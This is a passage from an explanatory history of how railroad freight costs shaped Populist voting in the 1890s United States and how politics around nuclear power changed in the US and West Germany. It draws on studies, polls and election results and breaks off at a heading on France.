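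The third reason is location. Klein and colleagues start from the fact that a farmer receives the export market price minus the cost of shipping his crop there. Suppose wheat sells for $1.00 a bushel in New York, costs 60 cents to grow anywhere, and costs 4 cents to ship for every 100 miles. Farmers can then at least break even up to 1,000 miles from New York, where freight costs 40 cents. If freight falls to 2.5 cents per 100 miles, the farmer at 1,000 miles receives 75 cents and makes a profit of 15 cents. But farmers can now settle as far out as 1,600 miles, where freight again costs 40 cents a bushel and they just break even.

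Cheaper transport can raise the average farmer's income and still create a new group of farmers who earn almost nothing above their costs. These farmers could read the New York or Chicago price in the local newspaper. In December 1890 wheat in the Dakotas sold for as much as 30 per cent less than in New York. Western grain also pushed down the price eastern farmers got for theirs, but they could switch to milk or vegetables for nearby cities.

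Klein and colleagues argue that western farmers thought this gap unfair. They do not try to show that it was unfair, and their evidence of farmers' views comes mostly from newspapers and party documents. The new settlers had also chosen to farm there, presumably with some idea of the price. The theory predicts that Populists should have done best where shipping cost most, which election returns can test.

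### Where Populists won votes

Klein and colleagues tested this on 2,297 counties in the 1892 election. They calculated each county's cheapest route to New York, using national rates of 23.1 cents per ton-mile by wagon, 0.63 cents by rail and 0.49 cents by water. A farmer 20 miles from the track and 1,000 miles by rail from New York would pay $4.62 a ton for the wagon and $6.30 for the train, plus 50 cents to transfer the load. They then compared counties within the same state, adjusting for factors such as mortgage rates, the foreign-born share of the population and how well the land suited wheat.

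The Populist vote was higher where transport cost more. In their abstract, the three economists mistakenly call the relationship negative, but they estimate a coefficient of +0.16 on the logarithm of the cost to New York and discuss the effect as positive. They also say that doubling the cost raises the Populist share by 16 percentage points. If they used natural logarithms, as economists usually do, the correct figure is about 11 points. The effect of the cost to Chicago was a little over half as large.

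Dense railroad networks had the opposite effect. An extra mile of track for every ten square miles of a county was associated with a Populist share about three points lower, and the effect was larger when the measure included track up to 40 miles away. Track density tests the complaint about monopoly better than the cost measure does. The cost measure uses one national rate, so it misses companies that charged more where they had no rival, whereas denser track often meant that farmers had a choice of lines.

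Eichengreen and colleagues found the same pattern for track in 1896 and asked whether it had decided the election. They estimated how Bryan's vote in each county varied with track, mortgage rates, crop prices and the make-up of the population, again comparing counties within states. They then changed one condition at a time in every county and recalculated the Electoral College result.

| Change made in every county | Does Bryan win? | Comparison with what happened |
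|---|---|---|
| Fewer miles of railroad | No, at any level | – |
| Crop prices fall by a further 20 percentage points | Yes | They fell by 22 per cent on average from 1886 to 1895 |
| Mortgage rates rise by 2 percentage points | Yes | The average was 8 per cent, and 14 per cent of counties were at 10 or more |
| Crop prices fall by a further 10 points and mortgage rates rise by 1 | Yes | – |

Railroads made no difference to the result, partly because their effect was small and partly because McKinley easily won most of the states with the most track to remove. It is hard to find a cause for the two-point rise in mortgage rates, even though the rise looks modest. Each additional bank in a county was associated with a rate about 0.07 points lower, so a two-point rise would require about 28 fewer banks per county, but 40 per cent of counties had no bank at all. The small railroad effect may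 also reflect the campaign, since Bryan had dropped public ownership. It is therefore weak evidence about how much voters cared about railroads in 1892.

The third study, Han and Milner's *The First Wave of Globalization and Electoral Populism in the United States* (2026), covers a longer period, following counties through presidential, House and governors' elections from 1870 to 1900. Han and Milner classified 65 of 279 parties as populist because they set a pure people against a corrupt elite and claimed to be the people's only true voice. De Bromhead and O'Rourke (2023), in *Should history change the way we think about populism?*, instead define populism as exclusionary identity politics and argue that the American Populists do not qualify.

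Han and Milner measured each county's access to ports, giving more weight to ports that handled more trade and less to those that were expensive to reach. They found more populist voting where access improved. In presidential elections, a one-standard-deviation difference in access went with a populist share 2.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of 8 per cent. The effect was stronger in counties that in 1870 already specialised in cotton, barley or wheat, the crops whose prices fell most over the next thirty years.

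Most of the apparent conflict with the 1892 result, in which Populists did better in counties that were expensive to reach, arises because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose shipping a ton to port from a county in western Nebraska cost $30 in 1870 and $15 in 1890, while the cost from an Ohio county fell from $8 to $7. Suppose also that the Nebraska county voted heavily for Weaver in 1892 and the Ohio county hardly at all. Comparing the two counties in 1892 would link Populism to higher shipping costs, while comparing each county with its own past would link it to larger improvements in access. The actual pattern was similar, with the largest gains in access on the central Plains.

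Han and Milner's explanation is less secure than their main result. They argue that access exposed farmers to falling world prices, and they show that crop prices fell more in counties with better access. But their price index applies national prices to each county's mix of crops, so it reflects which crops a county grew rather than what its farmers were paid. A cheaper route to port should make a farmer's local price higher than it would otherwise be, even if the world price is falling. Cotton and wheat farmers may have been angry about world prices whether or not their transport had improved.

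### When the winners are outvoted

These studies all concern farmers' anger. A separate puzzle is why farmers did not gain power. Rogowski assumed that people enriched by cheaper transport would also gain political influence, but American tariffs, which hurt exporting farmers, stayed high, and the Republicans who defended them grew stronger.

Scheve and Serlin (2022), in *Trains, Trade, and Transformation*, explain this by migration. When a railroad raises the price a farmer gets for his crop, he hires more workers, who move in from elsewhere. Because workers can move, their wages depend on demand for labour across the country, and tariffs raised that demand by protecting factories. So a labourer in a wheat county could reasonably favour tariffs even though the county depended on exports. Landowners became richer but made up a smaller share of the voters.

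In a hypothetical county of 1,000 voters, 700 own farms. Seventy per cent of the farm owners and 30 per cent of the other voters want low tariffs, a total of 580 voters, or 58 per cent. A railroad then arrives, raising the value of every farm and bringing in 500 labourers, carpenters and shop assistants. If the newcomers hold the same views as the other non-owners, support for low tariffs falls to 730 of 1,500 voters, or 49 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

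Scheve and Serlin tested the theory on counties between 1880 and 1900. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they controlled for the amount of track within 40 miles, so their comparison relies on changes to the network further away. An improvement of about one standard deviation in access to the nearest major port raised population by about 9 per cent and the value of farmland by about 17 per cent. It cut agriculture's share of jobs by almost three percentage points. The Democrats, who favoured low tariffs, lost about five percentage points of the two-party vote, and local newspapers used more protectionist language. The effects on population and votes appeared only in the more agricultural counties, as the theory predicts.

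Migration alone cannot explain the five-point loss. The Democrats averaged about 54 per cent, and if population grew by 9 per cent and every newcomer voted Republican, their share would fall by only about 4.4 points. With the strictest controls the loss is about two points, which migration could produce if fewer than a third of the newcomers voted Democratic. Either the smaller figure is closer to the truth or something else also reduced the Democratic share. For example, the newcomers may have included more men of voting age than the existing population, or long-standing residents may have changed how they voted.

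Scheve and Serlin's results also fit poorly with Han and Milner's. Scheve and Serlin found that better access had no effect on a measure of populist language in newspapers, while Han and Milner found that it raised the populist vote but had no consistent effect on the Democratic or Republican share. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Scheve and Serlin compared counties only with others in the same state and year, which removes influences shared by a whole state, such as a strong Populist organisation in Kansas. Han and Milner removed only influences shared by the whole country. Some Democrats in newly connected counties may also have switched to the Populists, but neither study can track individual voters.

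Rogowski's assumption therefore needs a condition, because a technology's winners gain power at elections only if they keep their share of the electorate or can turn money into votes. American landowners gained wealth, but the same railroads that raised the value of their land brought in people who wanted different policies. This effect depends on how easily workers can move, and Americans in the late nineteenth century moved a great deal. Where workers don't move, a local boom is more likely to raise their wages too, which gives them a reason to side with landowners.

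## Nuclear power in the United States: from consensus to division and back towards support

Opponents of American nuclear power mostly organised before the reactors near them had opened and worried about accidents that had not happened, whereas farmers and merchants had fought the railroads over prices they were already paying. In the 1950s hardly anyone objected to nuclear power. Sixty-nine per cent of people surveyed in February 1956 had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community, according to Walker's history of nuclear regulation, *Containing the Atom* (1992). Support fell from the late 1960s, and in 1978 utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century. Opinion has since swung back so far that in 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up reactor licensing.

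### A coalition the government built

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of the technology that had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A second Act, in 1954, allowed private companies to build reactors and required the AEC to promote the industry as well as regulate it. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber of Congress, handled all nuclear legislation, and Congress usually passed what it recommended. Neither party could hold more than five of the nine seats from each chamber, so Republicans and Democrats made nuclear policy together.

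In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) uses "uranium triangle" to mean the alliance of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The utilities got federal research and a legal limit of $560 million on the total damages they and the government would pay for any one accident. Reactor makers such as Westinghouse and General Electric also belonged to the alliance, as did the construction unions whose members would build the plants. In Wilson's scheme this was client politics, and the people who might one day live beside a reactor had no part in it.

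Other unions were less keen. Three of them, led by the auto workers, tried to stop a reactor near Detroit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. A few years later W. A. Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers, whose members dug the coal that reactors would replace, attacked the "atomic energy monsters in Washington". Unions divided largely according to whether reactors would create or destroy their members' jobs, although the auto workers objected to the danger of putting one so close to a city.

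In the early 1960s local residents also opposed reactors planned near an earthquake fault at Bodega Bay, in California, and at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City. Both utilities gave up after the AEC's staff indicated that a licence was unlikely. Later critics accused the AEC of approving anything and seldom gave it credit for discouraging these projects.

### How the monopoly ended

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made nuclear power their main example of how a powerful industry can lose its hold on policy in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the outline for a book that became a standard work on the subject. While the public is enthusiastic about a new technology, an industry and its friends in government can set up institutions that suit them, which Baumgartner and Jones call a *policy monopoly*. The monopoly depends on a favourable public image.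 If press coverage shifts from benefits to dangers, politicians outside the monopoly have a reason to take an interest, and opponents look for a court, committee or state that will hear them. Each new hearing produces more bad news, which attracts more politicians, so policy can change very quickly after decades in which little happened. Many political scientists had expected a steadier process, in which each group that organises provokes a rival that balances it.

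*Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991) calls the result "subsystem collapse", meaning that interests unfriendly to the industry can now affect policy "in critical ways". The paper tracks eight issues over decades, including pesticides and smoking, using coded records of magazine articles indexed in the *Readers' Guide*, New York Times coverage and congressional hearings. Such counts are good for showing what changed first, but they cannot show that bad press caused the new hearings, since something else might have caused both.

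Walker's account, based on the agency's records, gives a similar order of events. In 1965 *Reader's Digest*, which sold about 26 million copies, praised nuclear power. In January 1969 *Sports Illustrated* accused the AEC and the industry of ignoring the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers and lakes. Two hostile books followed that year. The publisher of one, Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan's *Perils of the Peaceful Atom*, advertised it with a mushroom cloud and the warning that peaceful uses "can kill you just as dead". Curtis and Hogan acknowledged that an ordinary power reactor cannot explode like a bomb. By 1971 critical articles had appeared in publications as different as the *Wall Street Journal* and *Playboy*.

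Public opinion followed more slowly. In 1967, 62 per cent of poll respondents favoured a nuclear plant in their own area. Support fell to 50 per cent in 1969 and 44 per cent in 1971, when only 30 per cent were against. The AEC responded with films, radio programmes and public debates. The more it promoted reactors, the easier it was for critics to argue that it should not be judging reactor safety.

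The first big defeat came in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. For effects other than radiation, the AEC planned to rely largely on other agencies' standards. Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay, sued together with the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC did not appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for about 18 months. This episode fits Baumgartner and Jones's model only loosely, because the law that the opponents used came from a much wider environmental movement, not from concern about reactors.

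President Nixon appointed a new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, that August, and in October Schlesinger told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its battles. In 1972 the AEC began hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. Three states and an alliance of sixty groups took part, and the hearings drew national attention to claims that the AEC had silenced doubters on its own staff. Congress then abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. In 1977 Congress also abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among committees with fewer supporters of the industry.

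States had more trouble influencing nuclear regulation. When Minnesota set stricter limits on radioactive releases than the AEC's, another federal appeals court held that federal law preempted them. But states still controlled land use and electricity prices, and a reactor could not easily open without their help with evacuation planning. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt later drew on the openness of the American system when he compared nuclear opponents there with those in Europe.

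### Who the opponents were

Residents who did not want a reactor nearby began most of the campaigns. Each had more at stake than most members of the public, and licensing hearings suited them because a good lawyer mattered more there than majority support. Scientists supplied the arguments. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin claimed that radiation from normally operating plants would cause thousands of cancer deaths a year, though Walker notes that their figures kept changing. The Union of Concerned Scientists concentrated on cooling systems. Consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader objected to the liability limit, and others challenged the cost of the plants before the state commissions that set electricity prices. The first national organisation, the Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, was not formed until May 1971.

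Environmentalists disagreed among themselves. In 1966 the Sierra Club's board accepted a plan by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric to build reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, in return for sparing the nearby Nipomo Dunes. David Brower, the club's executive director, fought the agreement, but members upheld it by about two to one in 1967. Brower lost his post in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth. The dispute was at first about which piece of coast to save, but by 1974 the club opposed all new reactors until the industry had solved its safety and waste problems.

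The movement also divided over tactics. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* distinguishes people who worked through ballots and licensing hearings from those who took non-violent direct action at nuclear sites. The first group wanted safer industry and accepted representative democracy as it was, while many in the second were critical of both industry and representative democracy.

### A lost vote and a moratorium in California

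On 8 June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have restricted existing reactors unless Congress or the operators removed the limit on accident damages, and unless two-thirds of the state legislature found that safety systems and waste storage worked. If these conditions were not met, plants would have had to cut output to 60 per cent and then by a further 10 per cent a year. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculated that nuclear power in the state could have ended by June 1987. Supporters called the measure a safety review. Opponents called it a disguised ban, which was closer to its likely effect because just over a third of the legislators could have blocked approval.

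According to *Nuclear Power Plants*, the state's record of the measure, voters rejected it by 4,048,355 (67.5 per cent) to 1,950,430 (32.5 per cent). Each side's official argument had a Nobel laureate among its signers. The president of the Sierra Club signed in favour, as did the president of a local branch of the electrical workers' union, although the campaign against the measure had stressed construction jobs. The utilities and manufacturers opposing it had $7 million to spend, and its supporters had $1 million.

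Money may have widened the margin, but voters paid attention to the question. Pacific Gas and Electric's *California's Proposition 15* reports that a record 70 per cent of voters turned out and that 97 per cent of them voted on the measure. The company thought most people found the measure too drastic. For *Evaluating nuclear power*, Hensler and Hensler (1979) interviewed more than 1,000 adults in two rounds. Most knew very little about reactors. Opponents of nuclear power thought it generally risky, and the belief most closely tied to their opinion was that radioactive waste would harm future generations. Hensler and Hensler found no sign that this opposition was part of a wider ideology.

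The opponents got much of what they wanted on new reactors anyway. On 2 June, six days before the vote, the legislature had passed three laws that exempted existing plants but put conditions on new ones. The most important condition required the federal government to first have a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. It still had none decades later, and Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Power Initiative (2016)* describes the conditions as still in force in 2016. The milder laws probably drew undecided voters away from Proposition 15.

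In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's waste law against a challenge under the same doctrine that had defeated Minnesota. The Court accepted the state's argument that a plant with nowhere to send its waste was a financial risk to customers, and held that federal control of radiation safety did not stop a state from acting on that risk. The Environmental Law Reporter had suggested in 1976 that a state could refuse a reactor on purely economic grounds. In November of that year, voters in six other states rejected measures like Proposition 15.

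### Seabrook and Three Mile Island

The movement's best-known protest took place at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where a utility was building two reactors on the coast. Opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance in 1976 and trained its members in non-violence. Eighteen of them walked onto the site that August and police arrested them. About 180 protesters returned three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site. Police arrested 1,414 people according to the Los Angeles Times' *20 Years Later, Nuke Protesters Do It Again*, and 1,415 according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*. Hundreds refused bail and spent almost two weeks in National Guard armouries. Washington police had arrested more than 7,000 anti-war protesters in one day in May 1971, so the Los Angeles Times was wrong to call Seabrook the largest mass arrest in American history up to then.

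In the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), NRC historian Tom Wellock credits the occupation with making nuclear power a national concern and inspiring similar groups elsewhere. In 1978 the Alliance's leaders accepted the state's offer of a legal rally instead of another occupation, and members who preferred direct action broke away. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. One reactor opened in 1990, and the owners abandoned the other for economic reasons.

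On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but critics had been describing this kind of accident for ten years. Tens of thousands marched in Washington that May. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 and then required changes at plants across the country. Activists could use the new attention because many already knew the subject well. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that opponents at Diablo Canyon and Seabrook had needed to learn reactor engineering and regulatory law to be credible.

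In the 1980s many activists moved on to campaigns against nuclear weapons, and state governments took over much of the opposition to nuclear power. On Long Island, Suffolk County and the State of New York argued that nobody could evacuate the area around the Shoreham reactor in an emergency. The utility finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

### Did the movement stop the reactors?

Utilities announced plans for 28 reactors in 1971 and ordered about 40 in 1973, but they ordered only about a dozen in total from 1975 to 1978. The decline began before the Seabrook occupation of 1977 and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so neither can have started it. The licensing battles of the early 1970s came before the decline, so the strongest case that the antinuclear movement caused it rests on them.

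The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* calls the growing burden of regulation "paramount" and says that opponents challenged 73 per cent of the licence applications filed between 1970 and 1972. Benson calculates that a construction permit took 14 months on average if the AEC issued it before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and 40 months if the ruling came during the review. The averages for operating licences were 21 and 46 months. These delays could be very expensive, because a utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 12 per cent for a nearly finished reactor would pay $120 million in interest for each year of delay and have no electricity to sell in the meantime.

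It is less clear that opponents caused the delays. Review times had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, before the ruling. Walker cites a study of delayed reactors from around 1970 which found that labour problems, licensing backlogs and slow deliveries of pressure vessels mattered more than protest. Benson describes a 1979 study by Cohen of construction-permit hearings, where officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet reviews took about 11 months longer where opponents had raised accident safety, while procedural objections made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that regulators were slow mainly because they were unsure about safety. Opponents may have made them look harder at questions they could not yet answer.

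The extra time may have improved safety. Benson found that, between 1984 and 2020, reactors whose operating licences had taken 10 per cent longer reported about 4 per cent fewer low-level safety incidents. He does not claim that the longer reviews caused the difference.

The economic explanation for the sudden fall in reactor orders starts with demand. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973, enough to double it in about ten years. Over the next decade it grew less than half as fast. A utility that planned for 7 per cent growth and got 3 would find demand about a third higher after ten years, and would need only about a third of the new capacity it had planned. High interest rates made reactors an even worse choice, because most of their cost comes before they open. Slow demand and expensive credit affected utilities across the country,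 including those that faced no protests, so they explain the fall in orders better than the protests do.

More recent reactors also support the economic explanation. Congress offered new subsidies in 2005, when the protest movement was far weaker. Four reactors resulted, according to AIER (2026), a free-market institute. The builders abandoned two during construction, and the other two opened in 2023 and 2024 after several delays and major cost overruns. Regulation may have contributed to those costs, but mass protest did not.

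Politics probably had more effect on reactors already under construction, where each month of delay cost the most. State commissions also tended to allow utilities lower profits after protests near their plants, according to research by Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza that Benson cites. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer from Ohio, gave the movement less credit. He said the industry "collapsed under its own weight" and the opponents were "gnats flying around the giant's head".

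### When the issue took on party lines

State governments divided along ideological lines in the 1970s. Benson counted the documents that each state filed when a reactor there applied for an operating licence. Liberal states filed no more than conservative ones before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, but for applications after it, a state one standard deviation more liberal filed about 0.8 standard deviations more documents. Since Hensler and Hensler found no such pattern among Californian voters in 1976, politicians seem to have divided by ideology before the public did. By 1980 the Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants as other fuels became available, while the Republicans wanted to build more.

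Voters later followed, but only partly. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that Democrats' support has passed 50 per cent only four times since 1994 and has never exceeded 54. Yet the parties are closer on nuclear power than on any other energy source, according to both Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), though the size of the gap depends on the question asked.

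| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup, March 2025) | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew Research Center, March 2026) | 54% | 38% | 16 |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, March 2026) | 52% | 42% | 10 |
| Put more emphasis on wind power (Gallup, March 2026) | 22% | 81% | 59 |

The first row shows independents separately, while the other rows count independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Leaners tend to hold weaker views, which probably explains some of the difference.

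### Why support came back

In Gallup polls, 57 per cent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in 1994 and 62 per cent in 2010, but a majority opposed it in 2016. Support then recovered to 55 per cent in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found a similar rise in support for building more plants, from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025. Support rose 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. In March 2026, 46 per cent told Gallup that the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since it first asked in 2013.

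Climate change gave environmentally minded voters a reason to reconsider nuclear power. When Pew asked people to explain their view in their own words, 40 per cent of supporters said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, while 44 per cent of opponents mentioned safety. Energy prices may also have mattered. Gallup notes that opposition peaked when gas was cheap, and that support recovered as inflation rose after 2021. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) found that 77 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats would convert old coal plants to nuclear, but only "if they could provide cleaner and more reliable energy", a condition that opponents would dispute.

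California's Democrats changed course too. In 2016 Pacific Gas and Electric agreed with unions and environmental groups, including Brower's Friends of the Earth, to close Diablo Canyon by 2025. In 2022 the legislature, worried about blackouts and emissions, voted to keep it open until 2030. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor and told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Biden signed it, and in 2025 Donald Trump issued four executive orders meant to expand the industry.

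The industry also found a new kind of customer in technology companies, whose AI data centres need large amounts of electricity day and night. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have all pledged to support more nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. These companies can pay more than an ordinary utility and have a large stake in expanding nuclear power, whatever they think about the climate. If they stopped needing the power, the pro-nuclear coalition would lose its richest members but might keep the voters who care about emissions.

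Support is still weaker for plants close to home. In March 2026, 53 per cent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45 per cent favoured one. Opposition was higher in 2001, when Gallup (2026) records 63 per cent against and 34 per cent in favour. AI data centres now face more local opposition than reactors, with seven in ten people opposed. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specialises in polling on nuclear power, says that supporters outnumber opponents six to one among people with strong opinions. Gallup found a smaller gap in 2025, when 29 per cent strongly favoured nuclear energy and 15 per cent strongly opposed it. When asked about a plant nearby in 2026, more people were strongly opposed (34 per cent) than strongly in favour (18 per cent).

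The remaining opponents again complain that the regulator lacks independence, a charge that helped bring down the AEC. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy argues that Trump's orders have ended the NRC's independence just as companies are proposing untested reactor designs. It warns that a serious accident under a weakened regulator could destroy public confidence in nuclear power for generations.

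## Anti-nuclear movements in West Germany, France and Sweden

Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany, France and Sweden organised within a few years of each other and borrowed each other's slogans, but only the Germans turned their movement into a party strong enough to write a phase-out into law. Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. France was getting 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power by 1988 and still gets about two-thirds. In Sweden's 1980 referendum, every option meant eventually giving up nuclear power, but in 2025 the Swedish parliament voted to help pay for new reactors.

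### Kitschelt's explanation

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements in West Germany, France and Sweden with the one in the United States. He looked to political institutions to explain their differences, asking how easily new demands reach policymakers and how well a government can carry out its decisions.

Kitschelt calls a state *open* if its parties and parliament take up demands from outside. In a 1983 book, part of which appeared in Slovene as *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, he added that someone must also combine those demands into a majority. A parliament of a dozen tiny parties might hear every demand without agreeing on any.

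A state is *strong* if the government has the money and staff to carry out a policy and few independent bodies can obstruct it. Federalism and independent commissions make a state weaker. People who fail to stop a government from adopting a policy often try again when officials carry it out, for instance by suing over a building permit, and they are more likely to succeed in a weak state.

Kitschelt predicted the tactics and results of anti-nuclear movements from whether a state was open or closed to its opponents and strong or weak at carrying out policy. He expected opponents to work through elections, hearings and lawsuits in an open state. In a closed state he expected them to march, occupy sites and press harder for changes to the political system itself. A strong state can adopt a new policy if it listens to opponents, or build the plants anyway if it does not. In a weak state, policy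 tends to stall whatever the government wants.

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | *Sweden*: opponents work through the parties, and the government can change course | *United States*: opponents use hearings and courts, and policy stalls |
| **Closed to new demands** | *France*: opponents confront the state, which builds anyway | *West Germany*: opponents confront the state, and policy stalls |

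### From Wyhl to the Bundestag

In the early 1970s the government of Baden-Württemberg, in south-western West Germany, backed plans for a reactor at Wyhl, in wine country beside the Rhine. Winegrowers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would block the sun from their vines. According to *The New Watch on the Rhine* (Milder, 2013), some 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site on 18 February 1975 and stopped the machines. Police cleared them out two days later, but a much larger crowd soon returned, which Swarthmore College's database of non-violent campaigns puts at 20,000 to 30,000 people. The occupation lasted most of the year. Students and scientists joined it, and the occupiers ran a "popular university" with more than sixty courses and talks, inviting supporters of nuclear power as well.

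Milder argues in *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics* that the protest began because winegrowers feared for their livelihoods, and widened because of how officials behaved. Members of the state government sat on the supervisory board of the utility that wanted to build the plant, which gave farmers and left-wing students a common complaint about democracy. The two groups had little else in common, and a shared dislike of one reactor would probably not have held them together for long.

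In March 1975 a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had let construction at Wyhl go ahead while lawsuits were pending. The state government negotiated a pause with the occupiers, and the reactor was never built. Other groups tried to copy the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in the north, and ended up fighting the police. Milder points out that the Wyhl occupation followed years of alliance-building, and that the police had learned from it too.

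The authorities issued the building permit for the Brokdorf reactor just after the 1976 federal election, and the company moved its equipment in overnight. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a study of 18 countries, credits the violent clashes at the site with making nuclear power a national issue and dividing both governing parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). West Germany issued no construction licences for reactors between July 1977 and July 1982.

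The courts contributed to the delay. A 1976 law required every precaution that science and technology allowed, which left judges to decide what was enough. Lawsuits permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before it closed. But according to one study that Kolb cites, German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost an estimated 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changing safety rules.

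Environmental lists also began to stand in state elections. In Lower Saxony in 1978, one won 3.9 per cent of the vote and the FDP fell to 4.2 per cent. Both were below the 5 per cent needed for seats, so the FDP lost all its seats. The lists could therefore hurt a governing party before they had elected anybody, which helps explain why the FDP and the SPD began to argue about reactors.

### What the electoral system contributed

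Activists founded the Greens as a national party in January 1980. The party won 1.5 per cent of the vote and no seats in that year's federal election. In March 1983 it won 5.6 per cent and entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, with 27 of its 498 voting members.

The Greens did not come first in any West German constituency in 1983, so they would have won no seats under American or British rules. But West Germany gave each party above the electoral threshold roughly the same share of seats as of votes. France elects its National Assembly in single-member districts with two rounds of voting. In the first round in 1993, French environmentalist parties together won more than 7 per cent of the vote, a larger share than the Greens had won in West Germany, but they got no seats. An anti-nuclear voter in France therefore had good reason to vote for a large party instead, and the large parties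 had less reason to worry about losing that voter.

The 5 per cent threshold made things harder for the Greens, but it also pushed the movement to unite. Two lists with 3 per cent each would have won no seats, but together they would have won about 30. Public campaign funding also helped, as an environmental list took 3.2 per cent in the 1979 European election and received several million marks without winning a seat. In 1990 the western Greens fell below the threshold, with 4.8 per cent, and lost all their seats in the Bundestag. Under the same rules, the Pirate Party, which grew out of internet politics, later entered four state parliaments but soon lost its seats.

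Opposition to reactors alone might not have got the Greens past the 5 per cent threshold. In 1983 NATO was about to station new American nuclear missiles in West Germany, and many people voted Green because they opposed them. The party also drew support from feminists and veterans of the student left. A coalition with several causes could survive a year when few voters were thinking about nuclear power, whereas the Populists had depended on the single issue of silver.

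### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the German phase-out

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995) used newspapers to count protests in four countries before and after the accident. Protests surged in West Germany. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but hardly more participants, and the Netherlands had no change. Contamination can't explain these differences, because in the first weeks it varied more between districts than between countries. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, the authorities told children not to play on the grass, while across the bridge in Strasbourg, French officials said that lettuces very similar to those in Kehl were harmless.

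Less than a month before the Chernobyl accident, 80,000 people demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria. The SPD had opposed the plant since 1984, and after the accident its congress called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. The party had lost national office in 1982, which made the change easier, and the Greens were competing for its younger voters.

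The SPD could act on its promise only in 1998, when it formed a federal government with the Greens. The government reached a deal with the reactor operators on 11 June 2001 (Money.pl, 2026). The operators accepted a gradual phase-out in exchange for a promise that the government would not interfere with them in the meantime. The law that followed in 2002 banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity to generate, equal to about 32 years of operation.

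The law survived one change of government, but in 2010 a coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU) and the FDP, under Angela Merkel, extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and within days Merkel took the oldest German reactors offline. Sixteen days after the accident, an election in Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had led since 1953, gave Germany its first Green state premier. In June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

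Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. That may well be true, but the electoral danger very likely played a part too. By then the Greens had changed what their opponents promised, which is the hardest part of the test for a bloc. They lost some of that influence after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022 the government, which included the Greens, kept the last three reactors running through the winter. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59 per cent of Germans thought it was wrong to close them.

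### Malville and the French left

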